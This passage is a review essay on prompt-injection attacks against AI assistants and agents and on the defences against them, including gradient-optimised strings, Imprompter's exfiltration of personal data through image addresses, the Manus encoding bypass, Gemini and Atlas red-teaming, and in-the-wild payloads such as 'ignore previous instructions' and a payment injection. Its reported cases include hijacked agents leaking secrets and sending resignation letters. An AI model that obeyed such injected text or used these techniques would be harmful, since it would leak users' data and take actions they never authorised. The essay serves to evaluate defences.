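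The objection is that the result is weak evidence of everyday risk, because the sender of the email usually has far less access. Chen, Peng and colleagues leave gradient attacks out of their main tests partly because they assume that an attacker can't get the weights. However, they also assume that the attacker knows the user's request, the rest of the data and the format of the prompt, which they acknowledge favours him. A test without gradients can therefore still give the attacker much more access than the sender usually has.

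Reporting these assumptions separately would help, because a text that works on many requests may still fail on another model. If readers take a white-box result for a single known prompt as an estimate of how often ordinary emails succeed, they will underestimate robustness.

The perplexity filter is the most concrete objection to gradient attacks. For a text of T tokens, perplexity is

exp( −(1/T) · Σ_t log P(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1)) )

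A text's perplexity is high when a language model assigns its tokens low probability on average. Liu, Yu and colleagues concede that their method is weak against perplexity filters, and say they want to make their injected texts more meaningful in future work.

Their objection that the filters need a lot of computation isn't very convincing. A filter only has to process the email once, without generating a reply, and it can use a much smaller model than the assistant. A better objection is that the attacker can include the filter in his search, as Zhan and colleagues did with great success. Their filter was fairly permissive, though. They set its threshold at the highest perplexity among the tool responses containing the original handwritten attacks, so that it would flag none of them. A stricter threshold might have caught more of the adapted strings, but would also have blocked more ordinary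 messages.

The length of the data also affects whether a perplexity filter detects an injected string. Suppose ordinary text has an average negative log-probability of 3 per token and an optimised string has 9. An email made up of 150 tokens of each has a perplexity of about 400, compared with 20 for ordinary text alone. If the same string is at the end of a 3,000-token document, the perplexity of the whole is only about 27. The filter would have to check the document in short pieces, and each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. A perplexity filter is a real obstacle to the strings of Liu, Yu and colleagues, but it may not stop them under all conditions.

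### When a hijacked reply can't do harm

Most of these scores measure what the model writes, so they understate the system's robustness when the application blocks the resulting action.

CaMeL (2025), short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, uses two language models, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains. The first turns the user's request into a plan, written as a Python program. The second processes untrusted data, such as the text of an email, but cannot influence which steps the program takes. If the user only asks for a summary, the plan contains no step that sends mail, and nothing in the email can add one.

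This separation isn't enough when the plan itself needs information from outside. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a report to the address in a colleague's email. An attacker who can write in that email can change the address, though not the plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, an ordinary program function checks these records and allows or denies the call. Here it could refuse to send the report to somebody who has no permission to read it, however convincing the email was.

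According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance", and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest". In tests by Choi and colleagues, however, the strictest version lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 50 percentage points. These assessments are compatible if the loss depends mainly on how strict the rules are, in which case developers should report security and usefulness for the same set of rules. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also expects the loss to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

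CaMeL, like other limits on actions, protects less against the false warning in the summary, because its rules don't check whether a sentence is true.

### Retesting StruQ and SecAlign

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, argue that developers have often tested the security and usefulness of their defences too narrowly. For StruQ and SecAlign, the developers' security tests mainly used a single injected instruction, to print "Hacked". To measure usefulness, they compared the replies of defended and undefended models with those of an old OpenAI model, davinci003. If both do equally well in comparison with such a weak model, the defence seems not to reduce usefulness, even if it does.

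Jia and colleagues compared the defended models with the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A language model chose StruQ's reply over the undefended model's in 21.6% of cases and SecAlign's in 36.4%, where equally good models would score about 50%. The researchers also used two benchmarks with known answers: the seven language tasks that Liu, Yu and colleagues had used, and MMLU-PI, which contains multiple-choice questions. In the table, usefulness is the average score on ordinary tasks, and the GCG columns give the score on the attacker's task, both from 0 to 1. The adaptive version of GCG marks the injected instruction with ordinary tokens that the model represents similarly to the defence's protected separators.

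| Benchmark and model | Usefulness | GCG | Adaptive GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, no defence | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Language tasks, StruQ | 0.54 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Language tasks, SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-PI, no defence | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU-PI, StruQ | 0.35 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| MMLU-PI, SecAlign | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The original figures under GCG were 0.04 for StruQ and 0 for SecAlign. The new figures come from only 50 cases for the language tasks and 25 for MMLU-PI, so 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.51 to 0.88, though even the lower end is far from zero.

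The score is harder to interpret than a success rate because it measures whether the model answers the attacker's question correctly. Without a defence, a handwritten attack scored 0.46 on MMLU-PI, where the model's ordinary accuracy is 0.45. The model probably followed the attack nearly every time but got about half of the attacker's questions wrong, so the score overstates its robustness. GCG is not limited by the model's accuracy because it optimises for the correct answer, whether or not the model could have worked it out.

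Chance can also make robustness look too low. MMLU questions have four possible answers. A model with 34% accuracy that ignores the injection still gets 66% of the user's questions wrong. If it picks among the wrong letters at random, it gives the attacker's letter in about 22% of cases. The handwritten attack scored 0.14 against SecAlign on MMLU. This could be entirely due to chance, though Jia and colleagues take it as a sign that the attack still works to some extent.

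They also tested GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to give lower priority to instructions in outside data. It remained useful, scoring 0.71 and 0.73 on the two benchmarks, but the handwritten attack scored 0.68 and 0.75. By the same reasoning, the attack took control of the model nearly every time.

### Detectors with perfect rankings

Developers of detectors often report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector gives a random attack a higher suspicion score than a random harmless text. An AUC of 1.00 means that the detector ranks every attack above every harmless text. But an application needs a threshold for flagging text, and the developer has to choose it before seeing the data. Suppose harmless emails score between 0.1 and 0.2, and all attacks score at least 0.3 but most score below 0.4. The AUC is 1.00, but a threshold of 0.5 lets most attacks through.

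In the tests of Jia and colleagues, Attention Tracker, which detects attacks from a model's attention patterns, had an AUC of 1.00 on both benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks on MMLU-PI. When they optimised the injected text against the detector, it missed every attack on MMLU-PI and 66% to 96% of those on the language tasks, where it had previously missed none. Another detector, PromptGuard, had an AUC of 0.92 on the language tasks and missed no attacks, but flagged 89% of the harmless data.

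In *PIArena*, the two detectors show nearly the opposite faults. Attention Tracker blocked almost every attack, but it also blocked so much harmless data that average usefulness fell from 74% to 15%. PromptGuard reduced usefulness only to 66%, but missed a quarter of the handwritten attacks. The versions or settings may have differed, and *PIArena* includes much longer texts. A threshold that suits one kind of data may be useless on another, and AUC doesn't show this.

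### Eight defences on one platform

*PIArena* tests eight defences on 1,700 cases from 13 datasets, including question answering, summarising and programming. The attacker wants the target model to add a phishing link, promote a product, or falsely claim that the user's quota has run out or the system has failed. In the strategy attack, a language model first rewrites the injected instruction in ten ways, for instance as an author's note. If all ten fail, it makes the text less conspicuous if the defence detected it, or more insistent if the target model ignored it. The table gives average percentages.

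| Defence | Usefulness without attack | ASR, plain order | ASR, handwritten attack | ASR, strategy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 56 | 72 | 99 |
| PISanitizer | 74 | 11 | 4 | 86 |
| SecAlign++ | 58 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| DataFilter | 63 | 37 | 22 | 58 |
| PromptArmor | 74 | 50 | 58 | 92 |
| DataSentinel | 55 | 26 | 12 | 45 |
| PromptGuard | 66 | 30 | 25 | 92 |
| Attention Tracker | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
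| PIGuard | 72 | 27 | 22 | 79 |

PISanitizer, which removes suspicious passages before the model reads the data, looks excellent in the first three columns and very weak in the last. On one question-answering dataset, the strategy attack succeeded against it in 85% of cases, while two existing search methods, PAIR and TAP, each succeeded in 5%, so testing with only PAIR or TAP would have hidden this weakness.

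SecAlign++ is *PIArena*'s name for Meta-SecAlign. SecAlign++'s loss of usefulness is probably not all due to the defence, because the table also compares two base models. The undefended model is Qwen3-4B, while Meta-SecAlign consists of defended versions of Llama models. The AgentDojo test has the same problem. SecAlign++ completed 19% of ordinary tasks, while the undefended agent, which used GPT-4o, completed 52%. Meta-SecAlign-70B had completed 84.5% in its developers' own test, so Geng and colleagues may have used the smaller version.

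In Geng and colleagues' results for the strategy attack, usefulness is exactly zero on all six long datasets for every defence that has a figure, even where the attack succeeded in only 2% of cases. This looks more like missing data than a real effect. They write that SecAlign++ keeps only 45% usefulness under this attack, but it averages 83% on the seven shorter datasets.

Geng and colleagues ran GCG on one dataset of news summaries, and the ranking of the defences changed. GCG succeeded against SecAlign++ in 86% of cases, more often than against the undefended model (63%), while their own strategy attack succeeded in 44%. Against DataFilter, which removes injected text, GCG succeeded in 4% and the strategy attack in 68%. They conclude that their attack outperforms white-box methods. That holds for most of the defences, but a developer who tested only with the strategy attack would have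 missed how badly SecAlign++ does against GCG.

The choice of injected instruction also affects the scores. For *PIArena*, Geng and colleagues had a model write the instructions and told it to avoid harmful requests that a model would refuse. Without a defence, a plain instruction succeeded in 56% of cases, whereas the plain instructions of Liu, Yu and colleagues, which had harmful goals and were tested on Llama-2, never succeeded. The *PIArena* instructions also fit the surrounding text. On one dataset, they succeeded in 70% of cases against GPT-5, 83% against Gemini 3 Pro and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, all models from 2025.

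When the attacker planted false information that answered the user's question, most defences hardly helped. The attack succeeded in 81% of cases without a defence and in 44% to 82% with seven of the eight defences. Attention Tracker reduced the success rate to 1%, but with this defence the application's usefulness on this dataset was zero even without an attack.

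## Observations of products in use

Unlike the systems in most of these tests, commercial assistants may have filters that outsiders don't know about, and their developers can change the model at any time. Outside researchers have shown that attacks on these products can work, and developers have measured how often attacks succeed in their own tests. Learning what real attackers do requires looking for the injections they have planted.

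### Texts optimised on open models

Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Imprompter*, optimised texts on open models and tested them on two commercial assistants, Mistral's LeChat and ChatGLM. Both could show web images in their replies, which the user's browser requests from an address the model writes. The optimised text makes the model collect names, contact details and similar information from the conversation and write them into an address on the attacker's server, so the browser sends them to the attacker when it requests the image. The image is a single transparent pixel, so the user sees only an empty reply.

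The right address differs from one conversation to the next, so each training conversation c_j needs its own target y_j. Fu and colleagues extended GCG to minimise the average over the conversations of

−log P(y_j | c_j, S) − λ · log P(y_syn | c_j, S)

y_syn is the shared beginning of all the targets and contains the code for an image and the name of the attacker's server. It gets the extra weight λ because the attack fails if the model makes even a small mistake in this code. The search almost never converged on such a difficult target when it started from the usual exclamation marks, so Fu and colleagues started from an English instruction broken up with punctuation marks. They also barred English words from the replacements so that a reader couldn't tell what the finished text was for.

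They optimised the texts on 24 conversations about matters such as job and visa applications, and tested them on 25 others, with one attempt each. The table gives percentages. The last two columns cover only replies with a correctly written address.

| Product and text | Address correct | Share of extracted terms that were personal details | Share of all personal details extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
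| LeChat, optimised | 100 | 70.4 | 41.2 |
| LeChat, handwritten | 44 | 80.2 | 48.2 |
| ChatGLM, first optimised text | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGLM, second optimised text | 92 | 34.7 | 63.0 |
| ChatGLM, handwritten | 40 | 89.1 | 48.1 |

Multiplying the first column by the last gives a rough figure for the whole attack. On LeChat, the optimised text leaked about 41% of the personal details and the handwritten one about 21%. On ChatGLM, the better optimised text leaked about 58% and the handwritten one about 19%. Optimisation therefore roughly doubled the leak on LeChat and tripled it on ChatGLM, but an attacker who could only write plain English would still have obtained about a fifth of the details.

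The abstract gives a success rate of "nearly 80%" for LeChat, but this matches the result for the open model (79.8%). The result for LeChat itself is 70.4%. Both percentages are the share of extracted terms that were personal, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

The first ChatGLM text shows how unpredictable transfer can be. It extracted some personal details from the open model, but the product returned only a term from the injected text itself. Fu and colleagues suspect that the product runs a larger and rather different model.

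They also optimised texts to steal keywords from general conversations. On the open models, the advantage of optimised texts over handwritten instructions varied widely. With Mistral's model, a plain instruction produced a correct address 86% of the time and an optimised text 90%. With the GLM model, the plain instruction for an image never worked, while the best optimised text worked 90% of the time.

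In these tests the optimised text was the user's own message, as if the user had copied it from a prompt-sharing website. Fu and colleagues point out that a web page or an email could also carry the text, but they did not measure how well that works. It would be harder, because the model would also have to treat outside data as an instruction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that optimised texts can transfer to a product, but weaker evidence that an attacker could succeed by sending one in an email.

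Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the attack on 9 September 2024. Four days later, the company stopped LeChat from displaying images from outside addresses, and the researchers confirmed that this worked. An attacker could still mislead the model just as easily into writing stolen details into an address, but the browser would no longer request the image. ChatGLM's developers had only just begun work on the problem when the paper came out.

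This attack depended on an open model similar to the one in the product, but *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have since obtained an optimisation signal from closed models too.

### A warning that came too late

In 2026, the security company Salt Labs attacked Manus without using gradient search. Manus is an AI agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus recognised it as malicious and told the user, but the researchers concluded that the agent had already been trying to follow the instruction when a security mechanism stopped it.

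Salt Labs therefore looked for a form that the mechanism would recognise too late, and found an unusual way to encode a piece of program code. Manus ran the code on its server while trying to decode the email, and warned the user only afterwards. The code in this test was harmless, and Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such reports. The attack no longer works.

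A test that scored only the agent's final reply would probably have counted this attack as a failure, because the reply contained a warning. The success rate of a gradient search can also miss much of the risk to a product. Here the weakness was that the agent could execute what it decoded, and the researchers found it by trying different encodings.

We can't tell from these demonstrations how often an attack would succeed, because people publish the ones that worked. The same is true of the attacks users posted soon after OpenAI launched its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Fortune (2025) described one in which hidden actions attached to buttons placed text on the user's clipboard. Success rates over many attempts come mainly from the developers, who choose what to publish about their own products.

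### Google's tests of Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed of these accounts. In their main scenarios, a conversation with Gemini contains a secret, such as the user's passport number. The user then asks Gemini to summarise her last email or a calendar event, and that email or event contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the right tool with the real secret, for example by sending the passport number to the attacker's address.

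The attacker doesn't know the conversation, so he wants a text S that maximises

E [ A(M(u, d, S), d) ]

over the user's requests u and secrets d. M is the model, and A is 1 if its output contains the correct tool call with the secret and 0 if it doesn't. This resembles the universal loss of Liu, Yu and colleagues, but it scores the attacker's real goal where they used a target sentence. In the experiments, the conversation and the secret varied while the user's final request stayed the same, so the results show universality across conversations only.

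Because A is either 0 or 1, a search gets little guidance from its failures. Shi and colleagues gave an example in which the attack told Gemini to replace the word "PLACEHOLDER" with the secret. Gemini often sent the email with the word "PLACEHOLDER" still in it, and it wasn't clear whether such a text was worth improving. They used three attacks that obtain a finer signal in different ways:

- Actor-Critic: one language model writes texts and another suggests improvements, based on the probability that Gemini gives to the attacker's tool call.
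- Beam Search: the attack appends random tokens to a plain order and keeps them if that probability rises.
- TAP: the score for each revised text depends on how many edits would turn Gemini's response into the desired tool call, so the attack needs only the response.

Shi and colleagues dropped GCG after Beam Search proved more efficient in preliminary tests at finding texts that worked across prompts. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks and repeated the searches against it. The table shows the percentage of new conversations in which the best text from each attack stole the passport number.

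| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

These success rates are for a single text that the attacker sends unchanged after testing attempts on the model. For Gemini 2.5, the successful searches took between about 1,600 and 12,500 queries. An attacker could run such a search cheaply, since finding a highly successful text against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

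Shi and colleagues report that training reduced attack success by about 47% on average, meaning the mean drop in percentage points over the six comparisons. The improvement was uneven, with success falling by an average of 85 points for Beam Search but only 26 for TAP. A developer who had tested only with strings of odd tokens would have found Gemini 2.5 almost immune, although a readable text worked in more than nine out of ten conversations. Beam Search is fairly simple, though, and a stronger gradient method might have done better.

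The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool. This may be why TAP lost nearly half its success on email and almost none on the calendar, though two scenarios are too few to be sure.

Shi and colleagues collected 1,799 prompts with injected texts optimised on Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model but 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that if they had relied on this fixed set and not run new searches, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

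However, searching against the defended model is sometimes the weaker test. In an earlier comparison of eight defences and three attacks on Gemini 2.0, the texts optimised without the defence did better in 8 of 24 cases. Shi and colleagues suspect an effect like gradient masking, so it makes sense to test a defence with both kinds of text.

All these figures are for the core model. Google adds further safeguards to the product, which would lower the success rates. In one experiment, the researchers placed a warning against revealing private information after the untrusted data, and TAP's success rate on the calendar fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning could stop the assistant from sharing information when the user wants it to. Shi and colleagues also think the warning may be overfitted to their simple scenarios, in which the attacker needs only one additional tool call.

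### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. Before settling on an injection, the attacker can try it in a simulator, which returns everything the browser agent would do, including its private reasoning. The attacker then revises the text and tries again. Outsiders can't see this reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over them.

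In one example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI reports that other attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and that some used strategies its human testers had not found. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

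The post gives no success rates before or after the update, so readers can't judge how much it helped. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Its system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, includes a score, but according to VentureBeat the score covers only known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services. Such a score can easily overestimate robustness, as Google's fixed attack set did.

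### Anthropic's figures and what they count

Anthropic publishes more numbers, but they come from different tests. On its page about defences for its browser extension, it reports results for an internal "Best-of-N" attacker, which tries and combines many techniques already known to work. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, so almost all the reduction came from the improvement.

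VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from the February 2026 system card, and the Opus 4.8 figures come from the May 2026 card. The table again gives success rates in per cent, with a dash where there is no matching figure.

| Model and use | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0 | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8 | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6 | 57.1 |
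| Opus 4.8, browser | 1 | 31.5 | 0.5 |

The same model could resist every attack in one use and be very vulnerable in another. For the graphical interface, if each of 200 independent attempts had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one would almost always succeed. The actual rate was 78.6%, so some cases were probably much harder than others. Even with the safeguards, an attacker who could try 200 times succeeded in more than half of the cases.

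Opus 4.8's rate of 31.5%, compared with 8.0% for Opus 4.5, does not show that the newer model is worse, because the newer test is probably harder. In the Opus 4.8 card, the older Sonnet 4.6 has a rate of 50.7% without safeguards, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards matter far more than the choice between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, as they reduce Opus 4.8's rate to 0.5%, and to zero in 129 test environments when the model answers without extended reasoning.

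The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a zero success rate for attacks on browser agents using Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5% with safeguards and 31.5% without them, so the size of the improvement depends on whether the Opus 5 result includes safeguards. If the scenarios were independent, zero successes in 129 would still be compatible with a true success rate of almost 3%, and that limit applies only to the attacks tested.

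Anthropic's results also include a more general test, run by the security firm Gray Swan, that allows comparisons between companies. The percentages below come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 |
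| Muse Spark | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8 |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The lead over other companies' models is large, but Anthropic may know more about preparing its models for tests it reports itself. Other attacks, including the near-target injections of Gong and colleagues, also succeed much more often against Opus 5.

### Injections on the open web

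In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint described ten injections that its researchers had found on web pages. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* explains, they relied on plain phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions or a condition addressed to any large language model that might be reading. Their aims varied a lot:

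- One falsely claimed that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page.
- One told the model to credit the content to a particular person and recommend him for consulting work.
- One tried to make a coding assistant delete files.
- One asked for a secret key that gives access to other software, and told the model not to analyse the code.
- One contained a payment link, an amount of $5,000 and full instructions for the transaction.

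Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani infers from the detail in the payment injection that somebody meant it for immediate use. That seems plausible, but the report of the ten injections mentions no victims. The payment attack needs an agent that can spend money without asking the user, and the deletion attack needs one that can run commands. Fewer people have given agents this kind of access than have let them read email. In a Menlo consumer report cited by TechRadar, the figures were 20% for financial accounts and 36% for email.

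Ten examples don't tell us how common such injections are, and finding them doesn't show that they work. Developers have trained their models to resist old phrases of this kind. The phrases may still succeed against a cheap or badly configured agent, and an attacker who plants them on many pages needs only a few such agents. Attackers may also be getting better equipped. By August 2026, criminals were developing tools for these attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

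Judging from Infosecurity Magazine's descriptions, none of the ten injections appears to use gradient-optimised text. Attackers have good reason not to use it. A handwritten phrase costs nothing, and an attacker who wants a more effective injection can have a language model revise readable texts, which worked against Gemini for a few dollars. A gradient search needs a suitable open model, and the text it produces may fail on the product, as the first one for ChatGLM did.

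Still, the absence of optimised text from these examples is weak evidence that nobody uses it. Researchers who search the web for well-known phrases will not find a string of unrelated fragments, which can pass for a damaged file or a badly encoded page. They would also miss agent data injection, where a forged record contains no instruction. Web surveys don't cover private email either, and the victim of an attack like the one on LeChat would see only an empty reply and might never report it. The companies that run the assistants are better placed to notice such attacks. OpenAI writes that it looks for attacks across its platform and uses what it finds to train its defences, but its post doesn't give the number of real attacks or describe the texts used in them.
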